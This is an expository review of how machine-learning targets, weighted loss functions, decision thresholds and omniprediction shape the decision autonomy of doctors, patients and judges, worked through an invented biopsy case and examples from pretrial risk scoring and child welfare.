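# How Model Objectives and Evaluation Procedures Affect the Decision Autonomy of End-Users

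## What does it mean for a user to decide for themselves with a model's help?

Decision-support systems are computer programs that give a person information or advice about a choice but leave the choice to them. Doctors use them to estimate a patient's risk of disease, judges use them in parole decisions, and many people now ask chatbots similar questions. Most current systems use machine learning, in which a program called a model learns patterns from past cases and applies them to new ones. Before anyone uses the model, its builders decide what it should predict, which errors count against it in training, and what test it has to pass. Users seldom see these decisions, some of which settle matters that users would have wanted to decide for themselves.

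Decision autonomy is a person's ability to make a decision on their own authority, for their own reasons, from options they can see and assess. It requires more than making the final click. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of research on human-computer interaction, separates material autonomy (real authority over a decision and the practical capacity to use it) from perceived autonomy, the feeling of being free. A person can feel free without having that authority. One anonymous participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts in repeated rounds, raised their rating of developers' responsibility because developers define the objectives and constraints that preserve or erode autonomy.

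### A biopsy, and the tool behind it

An invented case shows where those objectives enter a decision. A doctor and her patient must decide whether he should have a biopsy, the removal of a small piece of tissue to look for cancer. A biopsy can find a dangerous tumour early, but it can also cause bleeding or infection, or find a slow-growing tumour that would never have caused him problems. The hospital has bought a tool that reads the patient's records and displays a risk score, which for him is 20%.

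The builders of the tool first had to choose a target, the quantity that the model learns to predict. The patient wants to know whether he has a cancer that will harm him if untreated. Hospital records do not contain that information, so the builders instead used whether a pathologist found cancer in earlier patients' tissue. Such a measurable stand-in is called a proxy target. *Safeguarding Autonomy* (Subías-Beltrán, Pujol and de Lecuona, 2025) gives an example from criminal justice, where developers want to forecast reoffending but have data only on rearrest and reconviction, which cover only crimes that the police know about. In the biopsy case, the pathologist's finding is available only for patients who had a biopsy. It becomes the ground truth, the recorded answer that the builders treat as correct when they train and test the model.

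During training, the model predicts each earlier patient's probability of cancer, and a loss function scores the error. One common loss function, log loss, equals −ln(p) if the patient turned out to have cancer and −ln(1 − p) if he did not, where p is the predicted probability. A prediction of 20% therefore has a loss of 1.61 if the biopsy found cancer and 0.22 if it found none. The training procedure adjusts the model to minimize the average loss over all the earlier patients. That average does not take into account how much the patient dreads the needle or what he has planned for the next ten years.

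People judge the finished model by a metric. The most familiar is accuracy, the share of cases the model classifies correctly, which counts a missed cancer and a needless biopsy as one error each. Validation is the wider procedure that tests whether the model is good enough to use, and it includes the choice of patients, labels and setting as well as the metric. A careful validation would also check whether the model's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 20% of the patients with a score of 20% turn out to have cancer.

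The tool can then show the doctor "20%", or it can show "biopsy recommended" for every patient above a decision threshold, the probability above which a person or system acts, which somebody at the company or the hospital has set at 10%. The same model can produce either display. Deciding on the biopsy involves predicting what will happen and weighing that prediction against other considerations, two steps that researchers have also separated experimentally. "20%" gives the doctor only a prediction, while "biopsy recommended" also includes a weighing, because the threshold reflects somebody's view of how much worse a missed cancer is than a needless biopsy.

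*The impact of artificial intelligence on the person-centred, doctor-patient relationship* (Sauerbrei, Kerasidou and colleagues, 2023) recounts the bioethicist Rosalind McDougall's objection to IBM's Watson, which ranked treatment options by disease-free survival. Even if the statistics behind such a ranking are flawless, one patient may want further treatment and another palliative care, and ranking by disease-free survival settles that choice in advance.

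### Whose autonomy?

The doctor is an end-user, a person who makes a decision with the help of a model's output. The patient is the decision subject, the person the decision is about. He is also an end-user if he sees the score and decides with the doctor. A prisoner whose parole judge consults a risk score is only a decision subject. The hospital bought the tool, may have set the threshold, and may have its own aims, such as fewer procedures or fewer lawsuits.

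A change can increase one party's autonomy while reducing another's. Suppose the hospital withdraws the tool because its doctors resent the second-guessing. The doctor gains discretion, but if she sends nearly everybody for a biopsy, her patient loses a number he could have used to refuse one. For reasons like this, *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022), a template for justifying the use of such systems, provides for a matrix that lists each group whose autonomy is at risk and the constraints on that autonomy.

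Patients and doctors do not have equal claims to autonomy. Funer and Wiesing (2024), in *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support*, argue that a patient's autonomy deserves respect for its own sake, even when he decides against all medical reason. A doctor's professional autonomy matters only because it helps her serve the patient's health and wishes, so limiting it is justified if something else serves them better. On this view, she has no right to ignore a tool that demonstrably leads to better decisions for her patients, though she may, and sometimes must, reject a recommendation that she has reason to think is wrong for a particular patient.

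If Funer and Wiesing are right, showing that a tool restricts doctors is not enough to show that the restriction is wrong. But their criterion includes both the patient's well-being and his will, and a test of how many cancers a tool detects does not measure whether its use respects the patient's will. They also note that doctors can be restricted for reasons that have little to do with patients, as when staff lack the time to review a recommendation or fear the legal consequences of departing from it.

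Sauerbrei and colleagues found the literature divided on whether AI will, on balance, strengthen patients or subject both them and their doctors to a new paternalism. Much of that literature is ethical analysis and opinion, so the disagreement is mostly about what could happen.

### Authority, authenticity and agency

Philosophers broadly agree that autonomy is self-government but disagree about what self-government requires. *Personal Autonomy* (Buss and Westlund, 2002), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adds that governing oneself does not guarantee a greater range of options in the future. Showing the doctor more options on the screen is therefore different from making the doctor more autonomous.

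Subías-Beltrán and colleagues break the idea into authority, authenticity and agency. Authority is the standing to decide. Drawing on Buss and Westlund, they note that a person exercises it even when following someone else, since she must first accept her own judgement that the other is worth following. Authenticity, which they take from Heidegger, means owning up to what one is and does. In the biopsy case, it depends on whether the decision fits what the patient cares about. Agency is the intention behind an act, an idea they draw from Anscombe and Davidson, who explained actions by the agent's reasons. A doctor who orders a biopsy to settle a worrying question shows more agency than one who signs the order because the form was already filled in.

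They use some of their philosophical sources loosely. They cite Kant for the idea of a free will, but Kant counted even a person's own inclinations as a source of heteronomy, or rule from outside the rational will. A patient who refuses a biopsy because he dreads it would fail that standard, yet he has decided for himself in the ordinary sense, which is the one that matters for decision support. They also classify Gerald Dworkin's "procedural independence" as part of agency, though it concerns how people come to identify a desire as their own. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, cite Dworkin under authenticity, where the idea fits better.

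Buijsman and colleagues work with two conditions, competence and authenticity. Competence covers capacities such as memory, planning and self-control. Subías-Beltrán and colleagues treat it as a preliminary stage in which people acquire the skills of an autonomous person. For authenticity, Buijsman and colleagues set a useful minimum, which is that people must be able to become aware of shifts in their own values. They cite an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues (2023) in which people wrote about social media with a writing assistant slanted for or against it. The participants' posts, and their opinions afterwards, moved towards the assistant's slant. Only 10% noticed the slant when it matched their existing view, and 30% when it did not.

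Subías-Beltrán and colleagues divide deciding into three parts: being well-informed, forming the set of options, and choosing. They map these onto Grisso and Appelbaum's (1998) account of decision-making capacity, matching understanding and appreciation to being informed, and reasoning to forming the options. Their earlier definition, in *The forgotten human autonomy in Machine Learning* (2022), had only two parts, being well-informed and being able to make free decisions. Treating the options separately matters for machine learning because a model's target fixes what it can output. A tool that can output only "biopsy" or "no biopsy" will never display "repeat the scan in six months", and a user may come to believe that there are only two options.

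So a tool can help with one part of a decision and harm another. An accurate score leaves the patient better informed, but the same screen may narrow his options, and a hurried appointment may leave him no real chance to choose. Subías-Beltrán and colleagues turn their framework into audit questions for developers. The framework rests on conceptual argument, and they do not test it on a working system.

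### Learning, delegating and being displaced

A hospital's records might show three patients with a score of 20%, all of whom had the biopsy. The records would look the same even if the decisions had little in common.

The first patient had told his doctor that he would accept the procedure if his risk was above 10%. She had guessed that it was 5%. The model's score changed her estimate. She explained the score to him, and he compared it with his own threshold. Both of them learned something from the model, but he decided how much risk justified the procedure.

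The second patient did not want to think about numbers. He knew that the hospital recommends a biopsy above 10%, found that reasonable, and asked the doctor to follow the rule. He thereby delegated the weighing step, which is itself an exercise of authority. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, says that any handover of decision-making authority should be explicit and intended, and in general not secret. People can also hand over work while keeping the decision. Most of the developers who took part in *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026) accepted work that an AI had produced without ceding decisions to it, and in design and human-facing tasks most wanted only suggestions.

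The third patient would have preferred to wait at a risk of 20%, but nobody asked him. The screen showed "biopsy recommended", and the doctor passed this on as the medical answer. Neither of them knew that the recommendation depended on a threshold. His judgement was displaced because the decision was changed by a standard that others had set, not by information that he or the doctor had weighed. This happened even though nobody lied to him and the score may have been accurate.

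Displacement can also happen at the prediction step, when the builders' question replaces the user's own. For example, a patient may read 20% as the chance that cancer will harm him when it is the chance that a pathologist will find any cancer.

In practice these cases overlap, and delegation can become less deliberate over time. Subías-Beltrán and colleagues describe a passive over-reliance, in which people stop acting independently out of overconfidence or weariness. A user may begin by handing over routine cases on purpose and eventually stop noticing which cases are routine. This may be why *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* puts people "delegating key decisions" and AI systems diminishing human control under a single heading. That grouping is defensible in a catalogue of risks, but it is too coarse for judging a particular tool because it doesn't distinguish the second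 patient from the third.

### The doctor who always follows the tool

Suppose the doctor has used the tool for a year without an override, meaning a decision against its recommendation. Her reliance, the extent to which her decisions follow its output, is complete. She has good grounds for it, because the tool did better than doctors with her experience in a sound validation study on patients like hers. Has the tool displaced her judgement?

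An argument in her favour goes back to the philosophers Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski. If an authority is reliably right more often than you are, you do best to replace your own reasons with its verdict, because mixing the two risks making the result worse. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, considers this argument for AI and rejects it. A tool may have missed something the doctor knows, and its good record makes her likely to assume it hasn't. An opaque model also gives her no reasons to replace the ones she has dropped. He proposes that she treat the output as one weighty reason among her own, deferring by default but holding back when the case lies outside the tool's validated domain, when there are signs of bias or recurring error, when a comparably reliable person or system disagrees, or when she has evidence the tool may not have considered.

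In an ordinary case, where none of these conditions holds, she also defers under Lange's rule, which looks much like the view he rejects. The two differ in what she would do in an unusual case. A doctor who checks for the four conditions every time is still making the decisions, unlike one who never checks. But if none of the conditions comes up in a year, both doctors will have a record with no overrides, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

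She may also be willing to check but unable to. A radiologist can see when a patient hasn't held his breath during an MRI scan and knows that the image will be poor, but Buijsman and colleagues point out that most AI systems give no comparable sign when they are failing. Lange accepts that few current systems meet the standard that would justify deference. Some dependence is still harmless. Buijsman and colleagues allow that a programmer who can no longer code unaided may have lost nothing important if she now produces better code with assistance. They worry more about people losing control over their decisions and values.

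Lange's argument is about belief, so it can only partly excuse the doctor. The tool's record gives her reason to believe that the risk is 20%, but not that a patient with that risk should have a biopsy. If she always adopts the score and then asks each patient what matters to him, she has learned from a good instrument two hundred times a year. If she always adopts "biopsy recommended", knowing about the threshold and content with it, she has delegated the weighing step. But part of that step was the patient's, and she could not delegate it for him. If he never heard of the threshold, the decision was displaced for him, even though she handed it over knowingly.

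## How do loss functions and thresholds settle trade-offs for the user?

A decision threshold is determined by the harm from each of two kinds of error. In the biopsy example, a false alarm (a false positive) is a biopsy on a patient who has no cancer, and a missed case (a false negative) is a patient with cancer who gets no biopsy. The harm from a false alarm is c_FP, and the harm from a missed case is c_FN. Each includes only the difference the wrong decision makes. For a healthy patient, that is how much worse off he is with the biopsy than without it.

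Suppose the patient's probability of cancer is p. If he has the biopsy, the chance that it was needless is 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × c_FP. If he does without, the expected cost is p × c_FN. The biopsy is the better choice when

(1 − p) × c_FP < p × c_FN,

which rearranges to

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

The right-hand side is his decision threshold, 1 / (1 + r). It depends only on the cost ratio r = c_FN / c_FP, which is how many times worse a missed case is than a false alarm. Charles Elkan, a computer scientist, set out this rule for machine learning in 2001. Net benefit, a measure of how useful a model is at a given threshold, uses the same arithmetic.

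Two patients who both have an 8% risk of cancer and agree about the medical facts can still have reason to choose differently. The first thinks a missed cancer would be 19 times as bad as a needless biopsy, so his threshold is 1/20, or 5%, and he should have the biopsy. The second thinks it would be 4 times as bad, so his threshold is 1/5, or 20%, and he should wait. If a needless biopsy counts as one unit of harm, the expected harm of having the biopsy is 0.92 units for either man. The expected harm of waiting is 0.08 × 19 = 1.52 units for the first and 0.08 × 4 = 0.32 units for the second.

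A tool that reports "negative" for every risk below 50% gives both men the same answer. That answer happens to suit the second man, but it sends the first home against his own priorities. Neither can tell this from the screen, because "negative" could mean a risk of 0.1% or 49%. A 50% threshold treats a missed cancer and a needless biopsy as equally bad, though it may look neutral.

By the same arithmetic, the hospital's 10% threshold treats a missed cancer as nine times as bad as a needless biopsy, whether or not anyone there thought of it that way. For the patient who would have preferred to wait at a risk of 20%, a missed cancer was less than four times as bad. Among patients whose risk is exactly 10%, nine have a needless biopsy for each one whose cancer is found.

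### Putting the trade-off into training

Builders can also use the loss function to set how much more one kind of error counts than another. Weighted log loss multiplies the loss for each patient who turned out to have cancer, −ln(p), by a weight w. With w = 99, an error on a patient with cancer counts 99 times as much as the same error on a healthy one.

This changes the number that the model reports. Consider a group of patients whom the model can't tell apart, of whom a fraction q have cancer. If the model reports p for all of them, their average weighted loss is

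−wq ln(p) − (1 − q) ln(1 − p).

Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives wq / p = (1 − q) / (1 − p), and so

p = wq / (wq + 1 − q).

When w = 1, this reduces to p = q, and the model does best by reporting the true probability. When w = 99 and q = 1%, both wq and 1 − q equal 0.99, and the model reports 50%. Other values follow from the same formula:

| True risk | Reported at w = 9 | Reported at w = 19 | Reported at w = 99 |
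|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 16% | 50% |
| 5% | 32% | 50% | 84% |
| 8% | 44% | 62% | 90% |
| 20% | 69% | 83% | 96% |
| 50% | 90% | 95% | 99% |

The weighted model's reported risk passes 50% when the true risk passes 1 / (1 + w), which is also the threshold for someone whose cost ratio is w. A weighted model with a 50% cut-off should therefore make the same recommendations as an unweighted model with this lower cut-off, if both have learned equally well. Weighting is attractive because an engineer can build the trade-off into training without changing the rest of the software.

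The trouble starts when the tool displays the weighted figure as if it were a risk. A user who knows w can undo the distortion with

q = p / (p + w(1 − p)).

With w = 99, a displayed 50% means a true risk of 0.5 / (0.5 + 49.5) = 1%, and neither of the two men above would want a biopsy. If they took the 50% as their true risk, both would have one, since 50% is far above either threshold. A user who doesn't know w can't recover the true risk from a single score, because the same 50% could mean 1%, 5%, 10% or 50%, depending on whether w was 99, 19, 9 or 1.

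A patient who carefully applies his own threshold can do worse than one who doesn't. Suppose w is 19 and the first man, whose ratio is also 19, applies his 5% threshold to the displayed score. He then counts the harm of a missed cancer twice, which raises his effective ratio to 19 × 19 = 361. He will accept a biopsy at any true risk above about 0.3%.

The weight does not necessarily express anyone's values either. *Misaligned by Design* (2025), a working paper by Autor, Caplin and two other economists, explains that engineers also use weights to deal with rare classes. If only 1% of the training images show pneumonia, a weight of 99 on those images makes the two classes count equally, and the engineer who chose it may have had no view about how bad a missed pneumonia is. A doctor who finds "w = 99" in the documentation could easily take it for a clinical judgement when it was chosen to correct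 for scarce data.

Autor and colleagues give the correction for any number of classes. When each class has its own weight, the correction is to divide each reported figure by its weight and rescale the results to add up to one. With more complicated loss structures, several different sets of true probabilities can lead to the same report, so no formula can recover the original. A hospital with records of its patients' outcomes could still estimate the true frequencies from them, but an individual patient could not.

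The distortion is also easy to miss in testing. In a yes-or-no problem, weighting doesn't change the order of the patients, so a test of whether sicker patients get higher scores won't reveal the distortion. Here it is a by-product of training, but a builder could also inflate a model's confidence on purpose to influence what users do.

### Does weighting at least make the model better?

One could accept all this if it produced a better tool. If missed pneumonias matter most, a model trained to give them more weight should learn more about pneumonia. Autor and colleagues call this the "aligned learning premise" and tested it on two kinds of image.

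Their main experiment used ChestX-ray14, which contains 112,120 frontal chest X-rays with labels for up to fourteen diseases. They kept the 91,324 images that had a single label, including "no finding", and trained a neural network to give a probability for every class. In one version, the loss function weighted a chosen disease 99 times as heavily as any other class. In the other, they trained with ordinary log loss and applied the weights afterwards, using the many-class form of the formula above. They repeated each version five times. They also scaled the weights so that both versions started from the same expected loss, because a difference in the size of the loss could otherwise have explained the results.

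They then ran a similar comparison with a different kind of network, a vision transformer, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard sets of small photographs with ten and a hundred classes. They gave the extra weight to the class that was hardest for the model, which was cats in CIFAR-10 and maple trees in CIFAR-100.

They scored both versions by the weighted loss, which weighted training is meant to minimize. They also computed a classification utility, which values the final labels as someone with those 99-to-1 priorities would. The table shows how much better the later adjustment did than weighted training, averaged over the five runs.

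| Class with extra weight | Reduction in weighted loss | Gain in classification utility |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 7.0% | 5.8% |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Infiltration (a shadow in the lung) | 1.4% | 0.0% |
| All X-ray classes, weighted by rarity | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| Cat (CIFAR-10) | 27.3% | 0.1% |
| Maple tree (CIFAR-100) | 15.4% | 0.9% |

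In every row, weighted training had a higher weighted loss than later adjustment, even though weighted loss is what it minimizes. Except for infiltration, even the worst run with later adjustment had a lower weighted loss than the best run of weighted training. The effect on final decisions was smaller and less consistent. For cats, the 27% reduction is a fall in weighted loss from 0.033 to 0.024, but utility rose only from 0.988 to 0.989, a difference nobody would notice in use.

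The adjustment is essential. Without it, the unweighted pneumonia model did worse on the weighted measures than the model trained with weights. A company that dropped the weights and kept a 50% cut-off would therefore give people with high cost ratios a worse tool than before.

Autor and colleagues explain the result by separating two effects of a loss function. It determines how the model should report what it has learned, which they call choosing, and how much learning more would reduce the loss. Weighting gets the reporting right but can weaken the incentive to learn. With w = 99, a patient with a true risk of 20% gets a reported figure of 96%, and one with a true risk of 50% gets 99%. Under ordinary log loss, the reports would be 30 percentage points apart. Telling these two patients apart makes little difference to the weighted loss, so training puts little pressure on the model to do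 it. In the extreme case where only one class carries any weight, the model can minimize the loss by reporting that class with certainty every time, without using the image. At extreme probabilities, however, weighting strengthens the pressure to learn, and they allow that it could help where the early learning is very easy.

A simpler cause may also contribute. By the paper's proportions, only about 190 of the training images showed pneumonia, and a weight of 99 gave them more than a fifth of the total weight. Putting so much weight on so few examples may make the model's learned probabilities noisier. Autor and colleagues reject a related statistical explanation because it would imply that unweighted training does better even without the later adjustment. This rejection seems premature, since the unadjusted predictions could do worse because they are on the wrong scale, even if they contain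 better information. The measured result holds under either explanation.

It is less certain how far this result extends. The paper covers only two image-classification applications, and nearly all the tests use an extreme ratio of 99 to 1. The researchers scored each run at its best point on the test data, which overstates the performance of both methods, although for pneumonia the later adjustment did better at every stage of training. The most important limit for the biopsy tool is that it has only two classes. In earlier work on yes-or-no pneumonia detection, three of the same researchers found an effect that was statistically significant but economically small. Elkan had guessed in 2001 that putting costs into training would make little difference, and for two classes he may have been about right.

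Autor and colleagues don't discuss users' autonomy, so what follows is an inference. Fixing the trade-off in training takes a choice away from users, and in these experiments it did not give them a more accurate model in return. Where weighting has almost no benefit or makes the model worse, accuracy is not a reason to settle users' trade-offs in advance. A model trained without weighting can also be used with a new cost ratio without retraining. There may still be other reasons to settle trade-offs in advance, such as the time it takes to ask patients what they want, or the mistakes they make with probabilities.

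### Whose cost ratio should it be?

Autor and colleagues write that the preferences in their imaginary engineer's system could be those of the doctors who use its advice, the hospital that buys it, or the software company, but they don't mention the patient's preferences.

The ethical case for letting the patient set the threshold is that, as derived above, it depends on a cost ratio. That ratio is a judgement about how bad one outcome is compared with another, and in a biopsy the patient bears most of the bad outcomes. Reasonable patients weigh these outcomes differently, and neither the training data nor an engineer's expertise can show that a ratio of 9 is correct and a ratio of 4 mistaken. A fixed threshold therefore imposes one contestable answer on people entitled to their own.

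McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, objected that IBM's Watson ranked treatments by a fixed value and that this value was covert, since nothing in the system prompted a patient or his doctor to notice that the ranking involved values at all. She proposed "value-flexible" systems, in which the individual patient's priorities shape the recommendation. She anticipated the reply that patients can apply their own values after seeing the ranked list, and answered that this reduces them to reacting to an order produced by somebody else's values. Her objection applies more strongly to a threshold, because a patient who sees "negative" has no list of alternatives to react to.

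*Ethics of AI in Medicine* (2024), a review of the main ethical issues, argues that value-flexible design isn't necessary. If doctors understand what a tool is designed to achieve and how it performs by other standards, they can explain this to patients and ask what matters to them. This argument is persuasive for a tool that displays a calibrated risk, or a weighted score with a published weight, but it fails for a tool that displays only "negative". Even if the doctor explains that the cut-off is 50% and the patient says his own is 5%, she can't tell him whether his risk is above 5%.

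Another reply is that thresholds are partly a public matter. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* compares them to speed limits, which balance safety against convenience and other goods, and calls for public deliberation about them. Its example is DermAssist, a Google app for skin conditions. Critics claimed that Google had accepted many false positives, particularly for people with dark skin, to avoid missing melanomas. False alarms worry the people who receive them and take up appointments, so a patient with a ratio of 361 uses clinic time that others need.

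The comparison supports a shared limit where one person's choice leaves others worse off, as in a screening programme with too few clinics. It gives less support to a single threshold for a biopsy that the hospital has ample capacity to perform. Even when capacity is scarce, the hospital could state its limit openly and let patients choose within it. Doctors have always had thresholds, mostly unspoken, and the review is right that a threshold is easier to examine when software records it as a number.

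Many patients have never thought about how many needless biopsies they would accept to catch one cancer early, and their answer may depend on how the doctor asks. Some will not want to answer at all. A tool therefore needs a default threshold for patients who express no preference, and somebody has to choose it. The need for a default doesn't justify hiding the risk from patients who do express a preference.

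### One forecast for many users

If users differ in their cost ratios, the builder needs a forecast that works for all of them. The oldest part of the solution is the proper scoring rule, a loss function whose expected value is lowest when the model reports the true probability. As derived above, ordinary log loss has this property, but weighted log loss does not. Squared error also has it, because if the true probability is q, the expected squared error of reporting p is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest at p = q.

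A small change to the loss function, such as using absolute error, can remove this property. The expected absolute error is q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p, or q + p(1 − 2q). For any q below 50%, this is lowest at p = 0. A model trained on absolute error would therefore minimize its expected loss by reporting 0% for both men whose risk is 8%.

*Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (2025) points out that 0–1 loss, which measures accuracy by counting one for each wrong classification, is proper because reporting the true probability never makes it worse. But other reports can do equally well. Reports of 8% and 1% have the same 0–1 loss, since any probability below 50% leads to the same classification. The users in this section need a strictly proper loss, for which the true probability is the only best report.

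A model that reached the minimum of a strictly proper loss would be calibrated, so users with different priorities could share it. Among 1,000 patients with a calibrated score of 8%, about 80 have cancer. Performing a biopsy on all of them would mean 920 needless biopsies, while performing none would leave 80 cancers unfound. If a user considers a missed cancer 19 times as bad as a needless biopsy, missing all 80 is as bad as 1,520 needless biopsies, which favours the biopsy. At a ratio of 4, it is only as bad as 320, which favours waiting. Each user can apply their own threshold to the same score, and on average they can't do better using the score alone.

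However, calibration is a weak guarantee. If 8% of all patients have cancer, a tool that displays "8%" for everyone is perfectly calibrated but almost useless. Users also need some assurance that the forecast is as informative as one from a tool built for their own cost ratio.

Computer scientists have worked on that assurance since 2022 under the name omniprediction, a term introduced by Gopalan and colleagues. The setting, as *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond* (2026) describes it, is one in which the same predictions inform many decisions with different loss functions, which the builder may not know at training time. The definition has three ingredients. There is a class L of loss functions, here one for each cost ratio a patient might have. There is a comparator class C of competing rules, for example every rule that recommends a biopsy from a weighted sum of age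 and blood results. And there is a tolerance ε. A predictor p is an omnipredictor if, for every loss ℓ in L,

E[ℓ(k_ℓ(p(x)), y)] ≤ min over c in C of E[ℓ(c(x), y)] + ε.

Here x is what the model knows about a patient, y is the outcome, E is the average over the population, and k_ℓ is the step that turns a probability into the best action for loss ℓ. For the biopsy, k_ℓ is the threshold rule. A patient who applies his own threshold to the common forecast does at most ε worse on average than he would with the rule in C that is best for his cost ratio. *Panprediction* (2025) stresses that the choice of loss can come after training. The builder trains the model once and leaves the trade-off to whoever uses the forecast.

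Researchers have shown that such predictors exist and that computers can find them efficiently, at least for some classes. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (2025) reports that the original work achieved this for all convex loss functions, roughly those whose graph curves upwards like a bowl. Later work reached broader classes by combining calibration with multiaccuracy, which requires that the model's errors have no systematic relation to any rule in a chosen collection.

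Thresholds make the problem harder because a user's loss jumps at the point where his decision changes, and that point differs between users. Catering for a short list of thresholds, say 5%, 10% and 20%, won't necessarily cover everybody. *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond* notes that a fixed, finite list can't simply stand in for all possible thresholds unless the competing rules have only finitely many outputs, a restriction the paper describes as unnatural.

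It is also unclear how complicated the forecast has to be. A doctor can check a single score, which is a weighted sum of the patient's features that an increasing function converts into a probability. Earlier efficient methods combined about 1/ε² such components, or about 10,000 for a tolerance ε of 0.01. *Omniprediction with the Minimum Number of Linear Scores* (2026) examines whether a forecast needs more scores to work for many loss functions than for one. If a single score were enough, a forecast that leaves the trade-off to users could also be simple enough for them to inspect.

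Omniprediction can require far more data when outcomes are not just yes or no. *Sample Efficient Omniprediction and Downstream Swap Regret for Non-Linear Losses* (2025) gives bounds for general loss functions in which the number of examples grows exponentially with the number of dimensions of the outcome, and better bounds for particular families of preferences that economists use. A tool that forecast cancer, bleeding, infection and years of life together would face this problem unless its builders made assumptions about users' preferences. They would then be making in advance some of the choices that omniprediction was meant to avoid.

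### What a good forecast still leaves to others

The guarantee is relative to the comparator class C, which the builder picks. If every rule in C is poor, an omnipredictor may be poor too. The guarantee also assumes that the user treats the forecast as the true probability and takes the action with the lowest expected loss. It does not cover a patient who misreads a forecast of 8% or whose doctor never mentions it.

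Calibration also holds only over groups, so a calibrated score can be wrong for individual patients. Suppose that half of the patients with a score of 8% have features missing from their records that put their risk at 2%, and the other half have features that put it at 14%. The score is calibrated, since 8% of these patients have cancer. A patient with a threshold of 5% will have the biopsy, though if he is in the first half, he would have waited had he known his risk. A patient with a threshold of 10% will wait, though if he is in the second half, he would have had the biopsy had he known his. Both patients apply their own values correctly, but the score misstates their individual risk.

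Builders can reduce the problem by checking calibration within smaller groups. *Panprediction* extends omniprediction in this direction, with one predictor meant to serve many groups or tasks as well as many losses. But small groups provide little data. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* makes this point about precision medicine in general and gives figures for the model behind DermAssist. People with the darkest of six skin types supplied 46 of its 16,530 training samples and one of its 4,146 validation samples, and one patient is too few to establish calibration. Even 46 patients who all had a score of 8% would leave a margin of error of roughly plus or minus eight percentage points, too wide for a man with a 5% threshold to know whether his risk exceeds it.

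Finally, someone has to choose the outcome y. Every loss function in L scores decisions against the same y, so letting users set the cost ratio does not correct a proxy target such as the pathologist's finding.

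## What happens when the model predicts only part of what the user must weigh?

Even a patient who applies his own threshold to a calibrated score is relying on a proxy, because the score predicts the pathologist's finding rather than whether he has a cancer that will harm him. If the builders changed the target so that the score gave the exact probability of a harmful cancer, he might still want to delay the biopsy because he is caring for his wife until the spring, and no improvement to the score would account for that.

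A model trained to predict a poor target misinforms the user, and a better target would help. But even an accurate prediction may lead the user to give too much weight to the one thing it predicts, and greater accuracy will not prevent that.

### When the target is a poor stand-in

Tools that estimate a defendant's risk before trial use arrests or crime reports as a stand-in for crimes. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) calls this a mismatch between the construct, which is what the developer wants to predict, and the target, which is what the model is trained to predict.

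In a hypothetical case, two defendants each have a 30% chance of committing an offence before trial. Half of all offences lead to an arrest in the first defendant's heavily patrolled neighbourhood, but only a fifth do in the second's. If police arrest only people who have offended, a perfect model of arrests gives the first defendant a 15% risk and the second 6%. A judge who detains everyone above 10% will jail the first and release the second, though they are equally likely to offend. The model would pass a calibration test, because 15% of people like the first defendant do get arrested. More arrest data would not remove the difference between the two scores. Wang and colleagues expect errors of this kind to affect mainly Black defendants, because of over-policing and other biases.

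The judge can't correct the score herself, because she would need to know what share of offences leads to arrest in each neighbourhood, and that share depends on crimes nobody recorded. By contrast, a user can correct for the effect of a weighted loss function with one published number.

COMPAS is a commercial risk tool that many American courts use. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) treats the gap between the tool's outcome variable and what the tool aims to predict as a factual matter, not a normative one. The size of the gap is a factual matter, but somebody first has to decide whether the court should be concerned with any offence, only violent ones, or failure to return for trial, which is a choice about values. If the builder makes that choice, the judge receives a score that already reflects it.

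Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied a similar case, an algorithm meant to find patients with complex health needs but trained to predict future costs. Sicker patients cost more, but *Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables* (Guo, Gotz and Wang, 2026) points out that costs also depend on income, and so on inequalities in employment and pay. If two patients are equally ill, the one who can afford more appointments has higher costs and gets a higher score. A nurse who used the scores to decide whom to offer extra help would think she was ranking patients by need, when she was partly ranking them by how much care they already receive.

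A target can also mislead because it records what happened under existing treatment. Wang and colleagues describe a hospital readmission model that assigned lower risk to patients with asthma. Doctors had placed these patients in intensive care more often, and the better care reduced their risk. If a doctor sent a new patient with asthma home because of the low score, that patient would miss the care that had lowered the risk for earlier patients.

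### Present danger and future risk

In child welfare, the mismatch is partly between predicting future events and investigating current ones. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* (Saxena, Repaci and colleagues, 2022) examined the Washington Assessment of Risk Model (WARM), a form on which caseworkers rate a family during an investigation. More than 30 American states adopted it, and developers have since reused it in more complex algorithms. Its designers meant it to assess whether a family would be referred again or abuse would recur, but the caseworkers who filled it in were trying to establish whether a child was currently being abused or neglected.

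A high risk rating does not always mean that a child is still in danger. Saxena and colleagues give the example of a caseworker who finds that a child was sexually abused and enters a high risk on the form. She also finds that the child's main carer has acted to protect the child, so her written notes record no continuing danger. An algorithm trained only on the forms would learn from the high rating without the information in her notes.

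Saxena and colleagues measured how often forms and notes differed in 2,000 Washington State cases, using data in which earlier researchers had coded the caseworkers' notes as numbers. Where the notes described an unsafe home, the form recorded no risk in 31.5% of cases. The figure was 27% for economic hardship and 23% for a lack of basic resources. Conversely, where the notes indicated no concern about a child's ability to protect himself, the form recorded at least a moderate risk in 45% of cases. These ratings mattered because a Washington family with a low overall rating got an investigation that required no face-to-face contact with the child.

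These percentages show that the form leaves out information that caseworkers considered worth writing down. They are not error rates, because the same caseworker wrote both records, perhaps sometimes at different times, and either could be wrong.

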